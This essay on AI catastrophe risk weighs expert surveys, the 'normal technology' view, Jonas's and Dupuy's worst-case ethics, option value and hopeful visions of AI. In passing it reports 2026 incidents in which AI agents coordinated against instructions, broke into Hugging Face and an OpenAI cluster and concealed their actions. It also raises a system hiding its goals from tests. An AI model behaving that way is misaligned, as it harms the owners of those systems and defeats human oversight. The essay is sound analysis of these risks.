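The best-known surveys about AI catastrophe were done before 2025. At that time, nobody had seen a thousand AI agents cooperate against instructions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

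The second version describes only one way the first could come true, so it cannot be more likely. The higher answer it received shows how much responses depend on wording. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

In the same survey, the framing of the question had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

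The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts in four stages, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups moved little closer to agreement after months of debate.

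| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey; part of them for each question | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | As above | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists among the 89 experts | Extinction from AI before 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 superforecasters | Extinction from AI before 2100 | 0.38% |

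The newer panel looked at AI's effects more broadly. In spring 2026, 57.5% of its experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a loss of control was, since a person can think AI will most likely be good for the country and still see a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe. The experts also gave an 11% chance, on average, that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, for good or ill. That is the top level on a scale of technological importance that the statistician Nate Silver devised.

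In the panel's first round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and initially reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. This was a mistake, because someone can be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario without giving that scenario a 25% chance. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

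Selection is another problem, because most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. AI researchers know how models work, but few study how states or armies respond to an emergency. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and it is unclear how well their skill transfers to events decades away.

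Most importantly, nobody has a record of similar events to check the answers against. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of days on which they said there was a 10% chance of rain. But if humanity survives the century, that will be consistent with a risk of either 0.38% or 10%. We therefore can't use surveys to determine which number is right. They do show that many informed people think the risk is too large to dismiss, and that their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Carlsmith's separate premises are more useful for working out why the estimates differ.

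### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out one of the most influential alternatives in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

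*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change society slowly. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the paper distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, which all happen at different speeds. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital then has to find a use for it, test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Similarly, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their factories around them.

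Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. High test scores do not give a system money, equipment or legal authority, and people decide how much of each to give it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that people became powerful mostly through their tools, and that AI can be another such tool. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

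They prefer resilience to drastic prevention because forecasts are so uncertain. A resilient society can absorb many kinds of damage and recover. The medicine wholesaler, for example, would keep trained buyers and a separate activity log, which would help whether the trouble came from a misaligned agent, a hacker or a fire. Restricting powerful AI to a handful of organisations might prevent some misuse, but it would also concentrate power, and a failure at any one of those organisations could affect everyone.

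The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise parts of their view of AI as a normal technology. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now think AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and call for urgent action.

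Their concession about development matters more than it may seem. Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption, and AI companies start using their own models almost at once. The July agents attacked other people's computers before most of them were products. If METR is right about Anthropic, the industry that adopts AI fastest is also the one that builds the next generation of it. Hospitals and power grids may still adopt AI slowly, which would limit what a misaligned system could do through them, but that can't slow down what happens inside an AI company.

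The distinction between intelligence and power has held up better, though not on computer networks. The July agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face or to run one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they gained that access through skill. They gained no control over factories, courts or weapons, and it is far from clear that skill at hacking would get them any.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as support for their continuity hypothesis, the idea that AI progress and its dangers develop gradually enough for society to respond. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading, but a gradual increase in danger helps only if people notice each stage before the next one arrives. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in, and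 on Lifland and colleagues' timelines, that is a large part of the time left.

They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. They don't assume that today's methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to adopt standards for managing safety internally. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

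Hugging Face's recovery from the July attack shows the value of resilience, which can limit a Deviation and perhaps a Bounded loss. Resilience doesn't help after a Strict loss, because nobody would be able to rebuild. Preferring resilience to drastic prevention therefore makes most sense if a Strict loss is very unlikely, and we can't establish that from the surveys or the incidents.

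## Why give the worst case the most weight?

Preventative pessimism is the policy of giving the worst plausible outcome the most weight in deciding what to do and say, whether or not it is the most likely. People can follow this policy without predicting doom. Someone who thinks an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe can still refuse to release it because of the other 10%, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. The policy appeals especially to people who doubt that anyone will know the probability of losing control before companies and governments have to act.

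The best-known philosophical argument for giving the worst case the most weight comes from Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher who was thinking mainly about ecological damage and genetic engineering.

### Jonas's heuristics of fear

Jonas starts from the scale of modern technology. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he recalls a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people's ploughs, nets and ships. Those tools could not exhaust the earth or the sea. Older ethics therefore dealt mostly with how people treated those near them, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote consequences. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and far into the future. They accumulate, many are irreversible, and they keep changing the conditions in which people act, so past experience becomes a poor guide.

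Our power to act has outgrown our ability to predict the results. Jonas concludes that we have a duty to find out as much as we can and to admit how much we still don't know.

Jonas turned this into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that when the stakes are this high and predictions this unreliable, people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*). People who wrongly believe the gloomy forecast lose some benefits or get them late, but those who wrongly believe the hopeful one may have no chance to correct the mistake.

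The rule rests on an axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole. Because the axiom protects humanity's essence as well as its survival, it also rules out a future in which people are healthy and well fed but can no longer take responsibility for anything. Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which ordinary fear already helps to prevent, than about a gradual catastrophe that people start and then cannot stop. His argument therefore applies to gradual disempowerment as well as to an AI takeover.

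Jonas thinks fear can be a heuristic, an aid to discovering what people value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he writes. For example, AI systems might run a country's courts, police and food supply very well, but nobody could ever overrule them. A reader who recoils from this has learned that they want more from a government than good administration. The scenario only has to be possible, because it is an illustration and not a forecast.

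Fear also has to move people to act, which is harder when the victims are strangers who may live centuries from now. People fear a violent death without being prompted, but they have to cultivate fear for these strangers. Jonas says we have a duty to imagine the distant harm, and then a duty to let the thought of it affect us.

Jonas allows one exception to the ban on staking everything. According to passages collected in Gabriel's *Hans Jonas* (2018), it might be justified to avert the greatest evil, but never to obtain the greatest good. Jonas thinks the great ventures of technology fail this test because they aim at improvement, not rescue. An AI developer could reply that advanced AI is a rescue, but would then have to show that humanity faces a comparable danger without it. Under Jonas's rule, even a good as enormous as curing many diseases would not justify staking everything.

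The weakest part of the argument is the axiom, which Jonas at first simply asserts. One objection is that people who don't exist yet have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas answers that parents' responsibility for a child is also one-sided and doesn't depend on a bargain. This explains how a duty can exist without reciprocity, but it doesn't show that the duty outweighs everything else.

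His politics have also drawn criticism. Jonas wondered whether stopping an ecological crisis might take a well-meaning tyranny, or a "noble lie" like Plato's. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing while they can still do so voluntarily. That reading is charitable, but a government that wanted emergency powers could easily take the passages more literally.

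### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy goes further by recommending that we treat the catastrophe as if it were already part of the future. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he retells a parable by Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas. Noah, tired of warnings that nobody takes seriously, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died, that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

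Dupuy thinks the main obstacle to action is that people do not believe what they already know. He criticizes the precautionary principle for treating scientific uncertainty as the obstacle. Shores explains in *Diabolical Diagramming* that Dupuy blames the habit of picturing the future as a branching tree. If some branches avoid the disaster, drastic action today never feels absolutely urgent. Dupuy wants people to imagine themselves after the catastrophe, looking back on it as something that was bound to happen.

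Dupuy's argument is paradoxical, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe that is certain. Ordinary warnings avoid this problem because they describe only what will happen if nobody acts. A radio report of heavy traffic, for example, is still useful if drivers respond by taking another road. Dupuy cannot give this answer, because he treats the future as fixed. If the future is fixed, a catastrophe that never happens was always impossible, so there was no reason to try to prevent it.

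Dupuy accepts that the view is paradoxical and says that people already think this way about tragedy. When Oedipus kills his father at a crossroads, the killing is an accident, yet afterwards it looks like fate. On this view, an event becomes necessary only by happening, and until then it might not happen. This leaves room to act, but it also brings back the open future that he set out to replace, at least for anyone deciding what to do today.

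His method works better as an exercise than as a theory of time. An AI company could ask its staff to write the official inquiry into a loss of control in 2028, naming the decisions that led to it, and then look for those decisions in its current plans. Nobody would have to believe the disaster was coming. But telling the public that the disaster is certain would be misleading, and people who believed it would have little reason to pay for safety research.

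### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more exact argument for caution about decisions that cannot be reversed. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can still clear it or keep it, and it may learn which is better.

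The same reasoning applies to a powerful AI system. Suppose that building it now would benefit society by 100 units if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and do 1,000 units of harm if it is not. The expected value of building now is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Never building it is worth 0, so abandoning the project is better than building now. But suppose that society can wait, at a cost of 5, until it knows which case holds. It then builds the system if it is safe and abandons it otherwise:

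0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85

The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. Here the better choice is abandonment, so the gain is 85.

If society learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble as before and has lost 5 units. It should then abandon the project, for a total of −5, because building after the wait would be worth −15.

Most delays would provide partial information. Suppose that tests during the wait detect a share *q* of dangerous systems and never flag a safe one. If society builds whenever the tests find nothing, the expected value is 100*q* − 15. When *q* is below 10%, even a clean result leaves too much risk, so society should abandon the project.

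| Share of dangerous systems that the tests reveal | Value of waiting, then choosing best |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5 |
| 15% | 0 |
| 50% | 35 |
| 90% | 75 |
| 100% | 85 |

Above the 10% mark, each additional percentage point is worth one unit. The value of caution is therefore proportional to how much people learn during the delay. A six-month pause in which nobody studies the problem is worth less than a one-month delay used to run a good test.

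Waiting can be the better choice even if disaster is unlikely. With the same payoffs and perfect tests, waiting has a higher expected value than building at once whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. This calculation weights the worst case only by its size and probability. A rule based only on the worst outcome would forbid building the system even if the chance of disaster were one in a million, when the expected value of building would be almost 100.

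The case for waiting depends as much on irreversibility as on learning. If people could shut down a dangerous system after it had done 50 units of harm, building at once would also be worth 85, and they would learn about the danger by using the system. So those who expect AI failures to be containable, as Kapoor and Narayanan mostly do, have much less reason to wait than those who expect them to be irreversible.

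Delay can also do lasting harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but lets the planet keep warming. In AI, a less careful developer might build the system first. If there is a 50% chance that a rival builds the same system untested during the wait, the value of waiting falls from 85 to 35. Waiting is still much better than building now, but the drop shows why people who favour a pause usually want their rivals to join it.

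The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Few other studies have measured the effect.

Jonas's argument is less compatible with this reasoning than it first appears. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, notes that Jonas thought the uncertainty about technology could never be resolved, whereas lawyers treat precautionary measures as provisional and expect to revise them as knowledge improves. If Jonas is right, we learn too little by waiting for it to be worth much, and his argument supports abandoning a project rather than postponing it. He seems partly wrong in the case of AI, since researchers learned a great deal from the incidents of 2026 about how agents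 behave in groups. But a system that hid its goals might pass every test that a delay gave researchers time to run.

### Defensive pessimism

Psychologists use a similar phrase, defensive pessimism, for a more personal strategy in which people who are anxious about a task set low expectations and think through beforehand what could go wrong. Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and Self-Regulation*, classes it among the strategies people use to manage themselves, as when they diet or try to be more patient with their children.

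Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied defensive pessimism in the 1980s. Earlier research had linked both anxiety and low expectations to worse performance. In the first of two experiments in *Defensive pessimism* (1986), some people used low expectations to keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, interfering with this strategy made their performance worse, while the performance of those the researchers left alone did not suffer. Encouragement can be enough to interfere, because telling these people they will do well takes away the low expectations they rely on.

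In another paper, Norem and Cantor (1986) found that optimists tended to cushion the blow of failure afterwards, while defensive pessimists seemed to have done so in advance by how they approached the task. In Wellesley College's *Professor Julie Norem talks with the Globe and the Globe and Mail* (2013), Norem summed up the later research by saying that anxious people do better with defensive pessimism than when they try to be optimistic.

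The studies are good evidence that imagining failure doesn't always paralyse people. They are much less relevant to AI policy, because they concern individuals facing tasks such as exams, where a person can usually prepare and will soon find out the result. They also provide no evidence that calm people would benefit from expecting the worst. Preventative pessimism, by contrast, is a rule for making decisions, and an official could follow it without feeling anxious.

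### Precaution has victims too

Governments have written a form of worst-case thinking into law as the precautionary principle, which began in German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) separates weak versions from strong ones. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In one of the strongest, a conference on Europe's seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

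Sunstein accepts the weak versions and rejects the strong ones. He argues that a strong principle forbids everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Testing new medicines for longer protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could force small suppliers to close, leaving their customers to dig wells that contain more arsenic. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, and it is not clear that the radiation would have hurt them more than the anxiety, depression and suicides that followed the move.

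Sunstein argues that people overlook these victims because they notice losses more than missed gains, remember dramatic dangers more easily than dull ones, and tend to believe that nature is benign. The principle then seems to give clear advice only because they consider some risks and overlook others. For example, European governments have been stricter about hormones in beef, while the US has been stricter about mad cow disease.

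An AI pause could also harm people, such as patients whose treatments arrive years late. This is a decisive objection to any rule that forbids whatever might do harm, but a weaker one to a rule that compares the worst outcomes on each side. A society can notice the deaths caused by a slow drug regulator and speed up approvals, but nobody could correct a Strict loss of control.

This reply fails if delay has a comparable worst case. If advanced AI were the only effective defence against an engineered pandemic that could end civilisation, both choices would risk an irreversible catastrophe, and people would have to compare the probabilities after all. Even without such a danger, the victims of delay belong in the calculation. In the earlier example, they add to the loss from waiting, and if that loss exceeded 90, even perfect information would not justify the wait.

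### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. Sunstein uses this example to explain why some precaution is a sensible form of insurance. But a society would soon become poor if it insured itself against every conceivable disaster.

Multiplying probabilities by losses doesn't avoid the problem when there is no limit on the size of the loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units has an expected loss of 1,000 units, the same as a certain loss of 1,000. Anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could then demand almost any precaution, and an opponent could invent an equally terrible disaster that the precaution might cause.

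Jonas is especially vulnerable to this objection because, as Bertrand points out, he requires only that the worst case be possible. Preventative pessimism, by contrast, concerns the worst *plausible* outcome, which excludes disasters that somebody has made up. But nobody has a precise threshold for plausibility, so someone who wanted to dismiss AI risk could always set it just above the current estimate.

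But the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is about one in 260. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths already deserves extremely serious attention. The survey figure may be badly wrong, but a policy based on it doesn't require multiplying an enormous loss by a minute probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is far more likely than that, but their case for action doesn't depend on near-certainty either. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they write that even someone who put the odds of superintelligence killing everyone at fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. They add that people still need to understand the arguments, or the response is likely to be badly aimed.

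### False alarms

Warnings about low-probability disasters will usually look wrong afterwards. If someone warns about ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, on average nine will never happen. The warnings may all have been justified, but the public could reasonably start to ignore them, and might do so before hearing the warning about the disaster that does happen.

Dupuy describes the prophet's position as hopeless. If the disaster happens, nobody is grateful, and if it doesn't, everybody laughs, even though people may have prevented it by listening to him. Jonas thinks it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists in that case: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

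Some prophecies of disaster fail because people act on them, but that explanation could excuse every failed prophecy. Ten years later, a warning that saved everyone can look the same as a warning about nothing. Forecasters can help by stating in advance how likely they think the disaster is, what would cause it, and what evidence would change their minds. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster without better safeguards, a safe decade does little damage to their credibility. Dupuy's prophet, who announces the flood as a fact, has no such defense if it never comes.

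Trust also depends on whether people sound the alarm about everything, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't. They describe themselves as much more enthusiastic than average about nuclear power, genetic engineering and new medicines, and somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They make an exception for superintelligence because, in their view, no other technology thinks for itself, plots to escape or builds more powerful technology.

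This is a fair answer to the charge that they are gloomy by temperament, although people who are cheerful about most technologies can still misjudge one of them. Their warning applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, so years of safe experience with weaker systems would not refute it. That protects them from being accused of a false alarm, but it also makes it hard to find out in time whether they are wrong.

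## What is constructive hope, and what is the case for it?

Constructive hope means treating a good outcome as possible but not assured, and trying to describe it concretely. It doesn't require expecting success, and a person can plan for the worst, as preventative pessimists recommend, while still having a clear idea of what they want to happen instead. People who write about AI use "hope" and "optimism" for at least four different things, so a good argument for one may not support another.

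| Term | Meaning | Compatible with thinking that disaster is more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Expecting a good outcome | No |
| Hope | Wanting a good outcome and believing that it is possible | Yes |
| Existential hope | A chance that some event will greatly improve humanity's prospects | Yes |
| Accelerationist optimism | Expecting technology to bring a good outcome, and wanting to speed it up | No |

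Existential hope is a chance and not a feeling, so it can exist even if everyone is miserable.

### Hoping without expecting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), the standard account treats hope as a desire for an outcome and a belief that it is possible. Optimism requires more, usually a belief that the outcome is more likely than not. For example, a patient can hope for a cure without expecting one.

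The standard account has trouble distinguishing hope from despair. Suppose two researchers both want advanced AI to be safe, and both put the chance of that at 5%. One keeps making plans, and the other has given up. Their desire and belief are the same, so something else must explain the difference. The philosopher Andrew Chignell thinks it is attention, because a hopeful person dwells on the outcome as possible and a despairing person dwells on it as improbable. The psychologist Charles Snyder defines hope as a sense of determination and a belief that there are workable routes to the goal. Snyder's definition is the closest to constructive hope, because someone who can describe a route also knows what to do next.

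Philip Pettit describes hope as acting as if a desired outcome had a good chance of happening, just as precaution is acting as if a feared outcome did. If that were right, hope and caution would often conflict, since an AI company can't treat the same model as both safe and dangerous. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people usually look at the actual odds and consider them good enough to try, without pretending they are better. Her account seems truer to how people behave, and it allows them to be both hopeful and cautious about the same system.

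Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that hope is permissible only if there are adequate reasons for it, and that it is never required, except perhaps as a remedy. If so, advocates of hope have to show that it does some good, not just tell pessimists that they ought to be more hopeful.

William James placed "meliorism" between pessimism and optimism, as the view that salvation is possible but not guaranteed. Writing about religious faith, he asked for proof that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". Jonas's answer for high technology is that only mistakes made through hope may be impossible to correct. This is a strong argument against switching on an AI system because one hopes it is safe, but it doesn't apply to someone who hopes the system is safe and keeps it off until they know.

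### Bloch's militant optimism

Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* partly in answer to *The Principle of Hope*, a three-volume work of the 1950s by the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch distinguished a "cold stream" in Marxism, the study of material conditions that nobody can skip over, from a "warm stream", the attention to what those conditions leave open. He recommended "militant optimism", an active effort to realise tendencies that already exist rather than an assumption that history is going the right way.

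Bloch's test is useful for judging hopes about AI. People who hope for medical AI that stays under human control can point to narrow systems that already help doctors, but those who hope that a superintelligence will turn out to be kind need to point to something in current training methods that makes this a real possibility.

Bloch also believed that hope reflects possibilities built into reality, but few philosophers now accept this. John Rawls proposed a more modest "realistic utopia", a just society that people could reach under favourable conditions, even if those conditions are very unlikely. Albert Camus distrusted hopes for a social utopia because such utopias tend to become dictatorial. His warning applies to anyone so sure of a wonderful future with AI that they see no need to ask other people about it.

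### Andreessen's manifesto and Danaher's modest defence

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, present it as a challenge to prevailing pessimism about technology. Andreessen goes much further in the manifesto itself, complaining of a "mass demoralization campaign" conducted under names such as "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle" (404 Media, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*). According to Fortune (2023), he mentions regulation only when attacking "regulatory capture", along with corruption, monopolies and cartels. The Genetic Literacy Project compares the manifesto to a religious catechism because so many of its sentences begin with "We believe".

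Andreessen's accusation of murder assumes that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down lets people die. He is partly right, since delay does have victims, as Sunstein's examples show, but he leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent. Suppose a year's delay leads to a million deaths but lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves eight million lives on average, so by Andreessen's reasoning the accusation would apply to those who refuse to delay.

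In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher looks for a version of techno-optimism that is easier to defend. He defines it as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. In the strongest form, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is necessary and sufficient for this. In the weakest form, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive. Any version needs four premises: a claim about the facts, a set of values to judge them by, a judgement that the good outweighs the bad, and a claim that technology is a large part of the reason.

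Königs replies that a techno-optimist only has to believe that technology makes the world better. Danaher had already rejected that definition with an example. If the world is very bad, a future that differs only in everyone getting an extra ice cream each week would be an improvement, but hardly a reason for optimism.

Danaher concedes that strong techno-optimism about the future fails, because nobody can predict technology far ahead. Some climate models, for instance, assumed smooth technological progress, although past progress came in bursts and depended partly on luck. But the same ignorance undermines confident pessimism. Danaher therefore defends a modest, "agency-based" optimism that consists of four claims:

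1. It is at least possible that technology will help good to prevail.
2. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together.
3. People are more likely to do what is needed if they believe they can succeed.
4. They should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it.

The second claim separates Danaher from Andreessen most clearly. Danaher thinks good technology needs good institutions for choosing between ideas, and that markets select profitable ideas, which do not always help people.

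The third claim has the weakest support. Danaher's evidence is about individuals, such as patients with HIV or breast cancer who did better if they believed they could influence their health. The effect doesn't hold for everyone, since the defensive pessimists Norem and Cantor studied did worse when someone interfered with their low expectations. Applying evidence about patients to governments negotiating over AI requires a further inference.

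### What existential hope measures

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) arrived at the idea of existential hope while trying to define existential catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If people eventually escape, the loss was not permanent, so by this definition the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong.

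They propose instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. The origin of life on earth was probably one.

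Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 units, any other future is worth 0, and humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing. The expected value is 50. A regime then takes over, with a 2% chance that people will ever overthrow it and get their old prospects back:

0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1

The takeover destroys 98% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe. A successful revolt would raise the value from 1 to 50, which is a eucatastrophe. If the last chance of a revolt disappears instead, the value falls from 1 to 0. That is a second catastrophe, even though only one unit is lost, because the definition depends on the fraction of value lost.

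Oddly, this definition can give people who are more pessimistic about AI more room for existential hope. Suppose that a loss of control is the only thing that could prevent a flourishing future, and that a discovery cuts the chance of it to 5%. The discovery raises the expected value of the future from 10 to 95 out of 100 for someone who had put the risk at 90%, but only from 90 to 95 for someone who had put it at 10%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, so at most one of the two is right, but nobody can tell which. The example also shows that preventing a disaster can itself be a eucatastrophe. So although Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls eucatastrophe the natural inverse of catastrophe, the two ideas don't neatly divide people who prevent harm from people who do good.

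### The argument for balance

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known case for combining fear with hope in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He says people sometimes take him for a "doomer" because he talks so much about risk, but he concentrates on the risks because he sees them as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. Fear is one kind of motivator, he writes, but "it’s not enough: we need hope as well" (quoted in EDRM, *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, 2024).

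Those who argue for balance make three main points. The first is that people who aim only at prevention know what to avoid but not what to build. The medicine wholesaler could follow the rule "never let the agent alter its own log" by having no agent at all. Engineers can design a system to meet a goal such as "deliver 99% of orders within a day, with a buyer able to take over any of them", and check whether it does. Similarly, a civilisation could avoid extinction and still end up in one of many futures that its people would hate.

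Shared goals may also attract talented people and help rivals to cooperate. Amodei wants an outcome that leaves everyone better off, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles". This is plausible, but a shared goal can also start a race. Several companies want to cure diseases with AI, and each has reasons to want to be first. The more attractive the goal sounds, the harder it may be to persuade anyone to slow down. A goal encourages cooperation only if people also agree on how to share the benefits and which risks to rule out in pursuing them.

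Third, people who are certain of disaster have no reason to do safety research, and they may discourage others from doing it. People can work hard without hope, out of duty or stubbornness, but hope is probably easier to recruit with.

It is less clear how little of the hopeful message reaches the public. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 34% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. But the largest group, 42%, felt both equally, which suggests that many people have balanced concern and excitement without help from that message.

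In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) discusses the dangers of advanced AI and begins by warning against "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. His impression is that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025–26 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though the real danger was much closer than in 2023.

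His first criticism is correct but applies to few people. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, believe humanity can still choose not to build it. The second concerns tone, but a warning that sounds like a sermon can still be true. He also does not show that alarming language caused the political swing, which could have come from commercial pressure or competition with China. His advice to admit uncertainty and keep rules as light as possible depends on how strong the evidence is at the time. In January he thought much more significant action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. By September, after the summer's break-ins, he was arguing for a slowdown.

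Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, named both attitudes in the title of his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He says that whether or not AI systems are really self-aware, their apparent awareness of their situation is a symptom of something people can neither fully explain nor predict, which he finds "inherently very scary". So a person can be hopeful about the technology as a whole and still be frightened of today's systems.

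### Two futures in some detail

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which people have already dealt with the risks, but it says little about how they did so. In August 2025 the existential hope programme of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published *AI Pathways*, which tries to describe how people might reach a good future as well as what it would look like. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, which run to 2035, after interviews with researchers and technologists. In *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out*, the institute offers them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

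In the first scenario, Tool AI, developers build powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own. Many are narrow, and they inform human judgement without replacing it. The scenario is a way to explore whether such tools could deliver most of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence. A research institute might use one tool to predict how proteins fold and another to search for drug candidates, while its scientists decide which experiments to run.

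The second scenario is called d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. People also speed up technology in this scenario, but they prioritise whatever helps them protect themselves and coordinate from the bottom up. The fuller description in *AI Pathways* includes infrastructure that preserves privacy and systems built for resilience. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was among the contributors. The "acc" refers to accelerationism, but d/acc mainly accelerates defence, whereas Andreessen counts safety measures among his enemies.

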